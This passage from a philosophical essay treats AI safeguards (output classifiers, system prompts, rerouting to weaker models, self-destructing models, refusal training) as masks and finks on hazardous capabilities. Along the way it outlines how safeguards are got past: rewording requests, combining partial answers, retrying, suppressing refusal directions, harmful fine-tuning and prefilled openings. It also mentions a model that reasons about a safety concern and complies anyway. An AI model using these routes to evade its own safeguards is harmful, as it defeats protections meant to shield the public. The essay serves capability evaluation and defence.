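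The possession problem is that there may be no disposition to mask. A filter around a model that never learned any chemistry makes no difference to how often users get a correct synthesis route. The finkish problem is that the disposition may disappear when the stimulus arrives, in which case nothing is masked. This is arguably what happens when a system hands flagged requests to another model. Several things can also interfere with a disposition at once. Turyn imagines a novice sorcerer who doubts that he can cast his protective spell on a glass in time, so he wraps the glass as well. The wrapping masks the glass's fragility until the spell removes that fragility.

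Slightly reworded, Turyn's definition is that M masks X's disposition to give response A to stimulus S in circumstances C at time t if and only if:

1. if X underwent S in C at t, and until some later time t′ kept the property that gives it the disposition and remained in the presence of M, then X would give A less than if M were absent;
2. M is present at t; and
3. M plays a causal role in X's giving A less.

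"Less" can mean in a smaller proportion of cases or to a smaller degree. In Turyn's example, a glass that would break in 50% of drops breaks in 20% once somebody wraps it. The wrapping is also a mask if the glass breaks as often as before but less badly.

The wording of "less" is too loose. It requires only that the proportion or degree be lower in *some* set of test cases with the mask than in *some* set without it, which could happen by chance. Turyn's remark that the sets must be suitably large, together with the causal condition, rules this out.

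Condition 2 seems to exclude antidotes that appear only when they are needed. Turyn discusses a sorcerer who will send out a protective shockwave if anyone drops a glass. The sorcerer is there before the glass is dropped, although the shockwave is not, so his presence is the mask. Similarly, the filter is installed before any request arrives, so the mask is the filter rather than the act of halting an answer.

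A hypothetical example shows how much the two meanings of "less" can differ. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a dangerous procedure with ten steps. With no filter, the model answers 600 of them in full. Filter A checks finished answers and misses one in ten. Filter B stops every answer, but only after the fourth step.

| | People who get an answer | Steps in each answer | People who get the full procedure | Steps given out in total |
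|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 600 | 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Filter A | 60 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Filter B | 600 | 4 | 0 | 2,400 |

Both filters are masks by Turyn's definition. Filter A cuts the share of requests answered from 60% to 6%, while filter B leaves that share unchanged but shortens each answer from ten steps to four. Which is safer depends on whether users can combine partial answers into a full one. If they can get the later steps by asking about them separately, B may provide no protection.

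The measured success rate for B also depends on the evaluator's threshold for success. The rate is 0% if an answer must contain at least half of the steps, and 60% if a quarter is enough. Sharma and colleagues required half the detail in one test and a quarter of the topics (with at least two harmful ones) in another, so the results of the two tests are not directly comparable.

Turyn's remark that the glass and its packing together are not disposed to break therefore applies only to the perfect filter. A system with filter A has a weaker version of the model's disposition. If each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success, someone who makes twelve attempts is more likely than not to get the full procedure.

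### Two filter systems and their results

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with buying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to write examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers. They trained an input filter and an output filter on this text. At every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it halts the answer if the estimate is too high.

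Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to them. Each answer was scored by how much of the key information from a helpful-only model's answers it contained, which measures degree in Turyn's sense. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a method that got even half the detail on all ten questions. The filters protected some questions better than others. Only four submissions reached that threshold on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest.

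The most successful attacker got answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's to six of the ten questions, counting all of that attacker's submissions. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues treat this as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a longer process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them in a ten-step process is about 0.6%. The chance would be higher for an attacker who could retry each step.

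The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version guarded a model against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests with kinds of jailbreak that were not in the filters' training data, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also required 23.7% more computation. The tests included only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model. This is a sensible way to measure a mask, since an attack that would fail anyway can't show what the filters add. However, it means that the 86% figure does not estimate how often jailbreaks work in general.

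Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' requests to several versions of the prototype. The success rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model, 14% for one with refusal training, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The 16% is surprisingly low, because a helpful-only model has no safeguards to get past. They think the attackers had probably changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters, and so were no longer asking for quite what they wanted. If so, the filters weakened the stimulus before they blocked anything. Replaying the same requests without a filter misses this effect, because people who faced no filter would have asked plainly.

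Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, and tested the model on difficult multiple-choice science questions in the same format. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Random guessing would give 25%. So a user who gets past a filter may get much worse answers than the model can give, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that better ones would reduce accuracy less.

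Their paper describes the successor to the 2025 filters. The older output filter judged each answer by itself, so it could miss one that looked harmless unless read with the request. The new filter considers both. The final version adds a probe, a very small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. This system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the version that ran the larger filter on everything.

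Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, request and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
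| Answer checked together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages, cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last system looks best, but the counts are small. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the older design, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the target questions and payments changed. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal attacks on the two-stage system without the probe.

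The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore have some other cause than the new design, such as where they set the thresholds. (Some of the refused requests may have been hazardous, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower still.)

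None of these results is evidence that the models lost any capability. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it, and classes safeguards of this type as suppression by design. Filters offer little protection once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who can run the weights can leave the filter out.

### Three ways to read a system prompt

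A system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but it alters the model's computation, whereas Anthropic's probe uses the model's activations without changing them. The software joins the developer's instructions and the user's request into a single list of tokens, and the model computes its answer from the whole list. A model instructed never to discuss toxic chemicals may therefore decline a question that it would otherwise have answered.

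The instructions could be said to mask the model's capability, as packing masks the fragility of Johnston's cup. They meet Turyn's three conditions, since they are present, they make answers rarer, and they help to cause the reduction. But unlike packing, which requires no special features in the cup, instructions work only on a model that has learned to follow them. Part of what blocks the answer is therefore in the weights, and the prompt triggers it. Similarly, if a host asks Bird's irascible man to behave at dinner, the man still has to restrain himself. This doesn't disqualify the prompt as a mask, because Turyn requires only that a mask contribute to the reduction.

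Alternatively, the system prompt might be part of the stimulus. The model's input is the whole list of tokens, so a question preceded by a system prompt is a different input from the question alone. On this reading, a refusal does not count as a failure to show the capability, because the model never received the stimulus for answering. Lewis similarly added "without its antidote" to the stimulus for a poison.

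Turyn objects to this strategy in general, for two reasons that apply here. First, countless things could interfere, so no description of the stimulus could list them all, and ordinary claims about dispositions are far less specific. Second, even a complete description would not always settle the outcome, because a model that picks its tokens at random may answer once and decline the next time under exactly the same conditions. The strategy also conflicts with how evaluators work. They try several prompts to learn about a single capability, but if every prompt creates a new stimulus, tests under different prompts concern different dispositions.

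A third possibility is that the system prompt is part of the circumstances. Turyn borrows the philosopher Justin Fisher's idea that a disposition has three parts: a stimulus, a manifestation and the circumstances in which the stimulus should lead to the manifestation. An interior designer who says that a television is disposed to break when dropped and a construction worker who denies it can both be right, because they have different surroundings in mind. Similarly, a model might be disposed to answer questions about toxic chemicals under a chemistry tutor's prompt but not under a cooking app's. This fits well with Harding and Sharadin's account, which counts prompts among the background conditions, and it is a natural way to describe what a particular product does.

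Siddiqui and colleagues say that system prompts are easy to bypass, because it is hard to make a model reliably prioritize the developer's instructions over other text in its input. A user can sometimes change the model's circumstances by wording her request so that it cancels the system prompt, whereas no way of dropping a television in a living room turns the room into a construction site.

Whether a restrictive system prompt is a mask or part of the circumstances depends on how broadly we define the circumstances. Turyn allows broad dispositions, such as the disposition to break when dropped in an ordinary kitchen, which covers both wrapped and unwrapped glasses. If the circumstances are "use under any system prompt", a restrictive prompt is a mask because it makes answers rarer within them. If they are "use in this cooking app", the prompt is already part of them and masks nothing. The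 broad definition is better for deciding whether a model still has a hazardous capability, because someone can change the prompt without changing the weights.

An evaluator with access to the model can delete the system prompt and ask the question again, several times and in several wordings. If the model now answers correctly, the prompt was masking a capability. If it still refuses, the test does not show whether it has the capability.

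## Safeguards that remove the capability when it is called on

A removing fink takes away the causal basis when the stimulus arrives, unlike a filter or a system prompt. Martin's machine does this when it makes a live wire go dead. Some safeguards seem to work the same way. Several services send hazardous requests to a weaker model, and some researchers have trained models that lose their general abilities if anyone retrains them for harmful purposes.

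### Handing the request to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 also has classifiers that flag requests in a few risky areas, including hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the software sends it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. On tests of hacking skill, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 scored far higher. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the safeguards must explain the difference between their scores.

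OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that automated monitors watch each session and send suspicious hacking requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. This account is second-hand, though OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* confirms that such monitors exist. For the newer GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs extra checks on a flagged request and may let the user retry it on a weaker model.

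Whether rerouting is a fink depends on which thing is supposed to have the capability. Suppose somebody asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) that Mythos 5 could write and Opus 4.8 could not. Lewis's revised analysis gives these answers:

| Question from Lewis's analysis | Deployed system | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intrinsic property B? | It contains the stronger model and passes requests to it | Its weights hold what it needs to write the exploit |
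| Does it have B before the request? | Yes | Yes |
| If it received the request and kept B for long enough, would the two together produce the exploit? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it in fact keep B? | No, because the software redirects the request | Yes |

Both the stronger model and the deployed system have the disposition beforehand, but only the system loses it, because the software bypasses the model. Similarly, if the sorcerer replaced his glass with a steel cup before the hammer struck, instead of casting a spell on the glass, the glass would still be fragile.

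Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a block can come after the stronger model has begun to answer, and that the software then re-runs the request on the weaker model. For the stronger model this is an antidote, like any filter that stops an answer midway, but for the deployed system it resembles the fast circuit-breaker that Lewis offered as a realistic fink. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request only pauses the conversation, so the same classifier can be part of a fink or a mask depending on this setting.

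One objection is that the classifiers are part of the deployed system, so the system never had the capability. In Lewis's example, by contrast, the sorcerer is separate from the glass. But Lewis also accepted that one thing can have two opposite dispositions if one of them is finkish. On his view, the system is disposed to supply the exploit because of the stronger model, and also disposed not to because of the classifiers. If we follow Turyn in treating a glass and its packing as a single object, a system with perfect classifiers lacks the capability. This disagreement does not extend to the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

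Rerouting also removes only the part of the capability that the weaker model lacks. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would lose its one basis for fragility but immediately gain another, so it would still break. Similarly, if the exploit is easy enough for Opus 4.8 and that model's own safeguards don't stop it, the deployed system has swapped one basis for another and the user still gets the exploit. Anthropic seems to choose the substitute with this in mind. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 but flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which the company considers less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry it most.

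Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that was closer to a true fink. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, and it did not involve a second model. Anthropic said in the original system card (quoted in Willison 2026) that it would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic switched to visible rerouting within 48 hours.

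Changing the prompt alters the stimulus before the model receives it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's activations as it runs. It is a mask because it leaves the weights unchanged. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a small share of the weights or adds a few new ones. If the software applied such a change only for flagged requests, and the altered model could no longer do the task, the change would be a removing fink because it would remove the basis of the capability. If the altered model kept the capability but didn't use it, the change would be an intrinsic mask.

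Harding and Sharadin, who identify a model by its weights, would presumably say that even here the software had replaced one model with another. On that view no model can lose a capability, so none can have a fink that removes one. People usually talk as if a model survives some retraining, just as a wire survives going dead, and the idea of a finkish model makes sense only if we do.

### Models that break when someone retrains them

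The second candidate responds to retraining instead of a request. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples, which often restores its willingness to help. Henderson and Mitchell (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training models beforehand to make them hard to adapt to harmful tasks. In a small experiment on a BERT-style model (an early type of language model), their method largely prevented the model from learning to identify people's gender but still let it learn to classify their professions. Despite the name, the method was meant to make harmful retraining fail without damaging the model's other abilities.

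Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, set out to make harmful retraining do real damage. Fine-tuning works by repeatedly adjusting the weights in whichever direction most quickly reduces the model's error on the training examples. That direction is the opposite of a list of numbers called the gradient. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of size η on the harmful examples changes the error on the ordinary ones by approximately

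−η (g_h · g_b) = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the error on ordinary examples falls. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the error rises. The method, called SEAM, pushes the cosine towards −1 before the developer releases the model, so that each step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general competence. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the weights do, so there is no guarantee that they will stay opposed.

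SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Before any attack, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, against 51.6% for the original. They fine-tuned both models on 1,000 harmful examples, repeating each attack 20 times. A stronger attack here means one that takes larger steps.

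| Attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: general tests | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The model collapsed only under the strong attack. Under the weak one, it stayed harmless and kept most of its competence, so its protection there came from resistance to the retraining. When Wang and colleagues left out the part of the method that opposes the gradients, attacks barely affected general performance, which is good evidence that this part causes the collapse.

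One of their results is less favourable than they suggest. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness passes 10% while its general score stays above 30%. In one test they built the protection from seven of the 14 types of harm in their data and attacked with the other seven. The weakest attack left the protected model with 11.7% harmfulness and a general score of 49.7%. By their own standard that attack succeeded, although it raised the original model's harmfulness further, to 27.1%. They also say they have yet to test SEAM on very large models, or against attacks designed to preserve the model's general abilities.

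To apply Lewis's analysis, let the stimulus be harmful retraining and the response be becoming a competent model that gives harmful help. Before the attack, the model has an intrinsic property B, whatever in its weights supports its competence and its hazardous knowledge. If someone retrained the model and B survived, the retraining and B would together produce a competent, harmful model, so the model has the disposition. But a strong attack destroys B before that can happen, and nothing replaces it. The safeguard is therefore a removing fink built into the model.

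B can't be the complete set of weights, because retraining consists of changing the weights. Lewis noticed the same difficulty with glass. If striking a glass changed nothing intrinsic to it, the glass would not bend, so it would not break. B has to be something narrower that ordinary retraining leaves intact.

The fink also protects only against retraining. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) obtained harmful answers from SEAM-protected models without fine-tuning them. If the stimulus is a request rather than retraining, the models had the hazardous knowledge all along and their refusals masked it.

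Even against retraining, a fink protects a model only if it removes the capability before the attacker has a harmful model that still works. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning on four models. They did not test SEAM, but two of the six defences were also meant to ruin a model that is attacked. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat an error token in ordinary conversation. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. The researchers attacked each of the 24 protected models with three different step sizes, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it began. When Zephyr, one of the four models, was protected with CTRAP, the strongest attack raised its harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered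 its score on general tests only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

The opposite also happened with VAA, a defence meant to keep a model safe during retraining without damaging it. One model defended with VAA saw its general score fall from 45.5% to 25.5% as its harmfulness rose. We therefore can't tell from a defence's design whether it will work as a fink. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so individual figures may be partly due to chance.

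### When the test supplies the ability

A model can also pass a test for a capability that it lacked before the test. Suppose a chemist corrects a model's mistakes as it writes, until the text contains a working synthesis route. The chemist supplied the missing steps, much as the Hater of Styrofoam supplies the force that tears the dish apart, so the model has only mimicked the capability. Now suppose that an evaluator fine-tunes the model on chemistry papers before the test, to get its best performance. The model really can produce the route afterwards, but it learned how from the evaluator. This is a conferring fink, like the machine that makes a dead wire live, because the fine-tuning changed the model's weights, whereas the chemist's corrections did not.

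The model may have known nearly everything it needed and learned a single missing fact from the papers. Because Lewis requires a complete cause, his analysis implies that the model did not have the capability before the fine-tuning. A safety evaluator should still record how little was missing, because an attacker could also supply the missing fact.

It is often unclear whether fine-tuning has taught a model something or only made it willing to use what it knew. Kuo and colleagues argue that defences like SEAM assume fine-tuning teaches the model, although models pick up a lot of hazardous knowledge in pretraining. An evaluator could check by giving the same fine-tuning to a second, similar model whose pretraining data left out the hazardous material. If the first model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and the second answers 60, the fine-tuning could account for most of the first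 model's score. If the second answers only 5, the first model probably knew most of the answers before fine-tuning.

Mimicry is harder to rule out when people and models work together. In Anthropic's chemical-weapons tests, Mythos 5 gave better help to users with more expertise. Experts may have been better at drawing out what the model knew, or they may have contributed more themselves. Lewis notes that when two things produce a response jointly, we can attribute the disposition to the pair, and that is the safest reading when an expert and a model succeed together. To find out what the model adds, an evaluator has to compare similar people with and without it. Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and found that the model helped significantly, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

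Anthropic also gave six teams of biologists a problem in protecting crops from an engineered disease. Each team included an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The model may well have supplied the knowledge those two teams lacked, but with so few teams the result could also be luck.

A capability that needs outside help may still count, depending on how easily other people could get that help. HIV kills through other infections, and those infections are common, which is one reason to call it lethal. A model that needs only a hint anyone can find online is dangerous in much the same way, but one that needs a weapons specialist to operate it is more like Willie, whose brother does the fighting.

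### Predicting the next attempt

If refusal training masks a capability, a user who rewords a refused request is still asking a model that can answer it. If classifiers instead reroute her from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, then persuading it to cooperate gets her only what Opus 4.8 can do. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 unless she switches back. If she does, the capability is available again and the classifiers have to catch her new wording.

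Let m be the chance that the classifiers miss a request, and let p_s and p_w be the chances that the stronger and weaker models would supply working help. Her chance of success with Fable 5 is then

m p_s + (1 − m) p_w

Suppose the classifiers miss 2% of harmful requests, and the stronger model would succeed on 50% of such requests and the weaker one on 5%. If flagged requests go to the weaker model, a user's chance of getting a harmful request fulfilled is 5.9%, compared with 1% if the system blocked them. Most of that 5.9% comes from the weaker model, so better classifiers would hardly reduce it.

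One attempt can also change the conditions for the next. After a run of suspicious requests, OpenAI may temporarily apply its extra checks to everything an account sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can go further with developers who build on its models and temporarily withdraw access. Treating repeated attempts as independent would then overstate the attacker's chances, unless she can keep opening new accounts.

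A failed attack on a self-destructing model is little evidence that the next one will fail. Wang and colleagues found that a wrecked model is extremely hard to repair, but the fink destroys the capability only in the copy that the attacker retrained. If she downloaded the weights, she can keep an untouched copy and start again with smaller steps or different examples.

If a test gave the model a capability it lacked, or only made it appear to have one, the next user will probably do worse than the test suggested, because she has neither the evaluator's fine-tuned copy nor the chemist who corrected the mistakes. But if the weights are public and she can get similar training data, she can repeat the fine-tuning.

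## What refusal training changes inside a model

If refusal training masks a capability, the causal basis of that capability should still be in the weights afterwards. Two kinds of evidence would support this. Researchers might detect the refused knowledge in the model's internal states, and they might find that refusal depends on features they can suppress while leaving the model's other abilities alone. Neither is enough by itself. A model can hold information in a form that it cannot use to write an answer, and a refusal may have no capability behind it. (Whether something inside a model can mask the model's own capability is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

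### Knowledge that survives the training

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for refused answers in the activations of three small chat models. They used jailbreaks to get figures that such models often decline to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Separately, they recorded each model's activations on a harmless sentence that only named the country or occupation. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts the number from these activations. For the largest model, with nine billion weights, the predictions mostly correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7, and sometimes above 0.9. The smaller models gave weaker results.

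A probe might succeed without finding a stored answer. If a model's IQ figures for countries follow national wealth, for example, the probe could work them out from the model's representation of wealth. But probes fitted to the base models, which had only been pretrained, sometimes predicted the chat models' answers too, so in those cases whatever the probes were using had survived the later training. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested only numerical answers, and writing out a synthesis route takes much more than a number.

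Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat models by a different method. They ran a model on a true statement and a false one, such as two claims about which country a city is in. Then they copied activations from the first run into the second, one position at a time, to see which pushed the model towards answering "true". The maps they made this way show where the model uses its knowledge of the fact. For one eight-billion-weight model, the base and chat maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, although single positions sometimes differed considerably. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when copied into the chat model, but the reverse often failed, so the training had also added new representations.

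This is good evidence that later training leaves ordinary facts where they were. It is weaker evidence about knowledge of nerve agents, because it comes from facts about cities, which refusal training does not target. Du and colleagues also found that the base and chat versions differed much more in how they represent refusal.

### One direction or several

At each step, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. Some directions correspond to features people can recognise, such as whether a statement is true.

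Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction that largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. On a separate test, suppressing it raised one 14-billion-weight model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 9.5% to 84.3%. When they strengthened the direction, the models refused harmless requests as well.

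They also checked whether the suppression had damaged the models. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each of the five families.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
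| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three scores barely changed. The drop on TruthfulQA may have occurred because its questions, on topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, resemble requests these models refuse. If so, the features behind refusal also contribute to other tasks.

The result supports the mask reading better than a successful fine-tuning attack would. Fine-tuning can act as a conferring fink by teaching a model something. Suppressing a direction gives the model no information about chemistry, so if it then produces a correct synthesis route, it must have been able to do so already. However, Arditi and colleagues measured whether answers were harmful, not whether they were correct. One of their examples is a defamatory article about a president, which a model can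 write without hazardous knowledge.

Safeguards can also overlap. After the suppression, one Llama 2 model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. An evaluator who removed only one of these safeguards would have underestimated what the model could do.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment on another model and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested.

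Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, and requests for things the model could not do. Each kind had its own direction, and the typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening almost any of these directions made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The effects differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals.

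Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal and many specialised features that affect style and subject. Suppressing the direction for one kind usually left most other refusals in place, but suppressing what all 11 had in common reversed between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model.

The mask therefore seems to have several overlapping parts. This is consistent with the mask reading, since a cup can have more than one support inside it, but it affects how evaluators should interpret their tests. If a model still refuses after someone has suppressed one direction, other parts of the mask may be responsible. And because the common core also helps to produce refusals of impossible requests, suppressing it can make a model attempt things it cannot do. The model may then confidently make something up, in which case the refusal was not masking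 a capability.

Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detected harmful requests in its middle layers but produced the refusal in later ones, along a nearly unrelated direction. *HARC* (2026) found that, across five model families, the two were closely linked in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. Similarly, the safety mechanism on Bird's uranium pile needs both a detector and boron rods, and it fails if the rods jam, even when the detector works.

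### The first few words of a response

Other researchers have asked at what point in a response the training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written. They went through the answers token by token and compared the probabilities that a chat model and its base model gave to every possible next token. Their measure of the difference at each position was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

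D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. If the base model begins with a refusal 10% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time, D is about 2.2 (using natural logarithms and treating "refuse" and "comply" as the only two options).

In both the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, D, the difference between the chat and base models' predictions, was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. When the answer was given a harmful opening, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

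Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving base models the opening words of a refusal. Without those words, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so later training could make them look safe by changing little more than the opening.

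Little in the training would make a model change more than this. People who write example responses hardly ever write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only the responses a model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes that part.

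These results fit Harding and Sharadin's conclusion that preference training mostly changes how often a model tries. If the chat model continues a harmful answer nearly as the base model would, it probably still has whatever produces the later steps. But the comparison does not test whether those steps are correct, and the two models are small and old.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training methods and that developers can avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced training examples in stages, which made three models about three times as resistant to unsafe text overall. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but trained a model to assess each request before deciding how to reply, and the effect of the training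 spread across the assessment.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, which could cause failures beyond the opening words. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still recognise harm throughout a harmful response, and that this signal gets stronger as the response grows. Later in a response, models seem to lack a strong link from recognising harm to stopping.

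Deeper training masks a capability more effectively, but it is not evidence that the basis of that capability is gone. A model that is unlikely to write any step of a route may still have everything it needs to write those steps.

### Millière's argument about shallow dispositions

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that current alignment methods only reinforce shallow behavioural dispositions. Part of what he means is that the training leaves unwanted capacities in place and makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts, for which he cites Qi and colleagues, among others.

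The other sense, which matters more to Millière, concerns the disposition to refuse. Training rewards certain responses to certain kinds of request. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably refuse to explain how to build a missile too, but it may not refuse a request unlike any in its training. Millière thinks the failures that are hardest to fix come from conflicts between norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can describe a situation in which helping seems more important than avoiding harm. The model then follows whichever disposition the wording triggers most strongly. Con artists use the same method on people, but people can stop, consider what would happen if they helped, and overrule their first reaction.

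Newer models, however, do reason before they answer. Millière tested one of these, DeepSeek's R1, and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. In other cases it refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning already contained dangerous information. These cases are unusually direct evidence of a blocked capability, because the content and the refusal appear in the same response. But Millière gives only a handful of examples from one model released in early 2025, so we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether later models do it.

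He is more hopeful about training models to reason specifically about safety rules, as OpenAI did with its o1 model. This training reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, though on one benchmark o1 still failed against 28% of attacks that used the most effective jailbreak techniques. *ShallowDefend*'s assessment step is a later example of the same general approach.

Millière contrasts dispositions with a capacity for deliberation, though that capacity is also a disposition in the broad sense of the word. His point can still be made in terms of the stimulus that triggers refusal. Current training produces a disposition to refuse that only a narrow range of requests triggers, and he wants one that any harmful request would trigger, however the user presents it.

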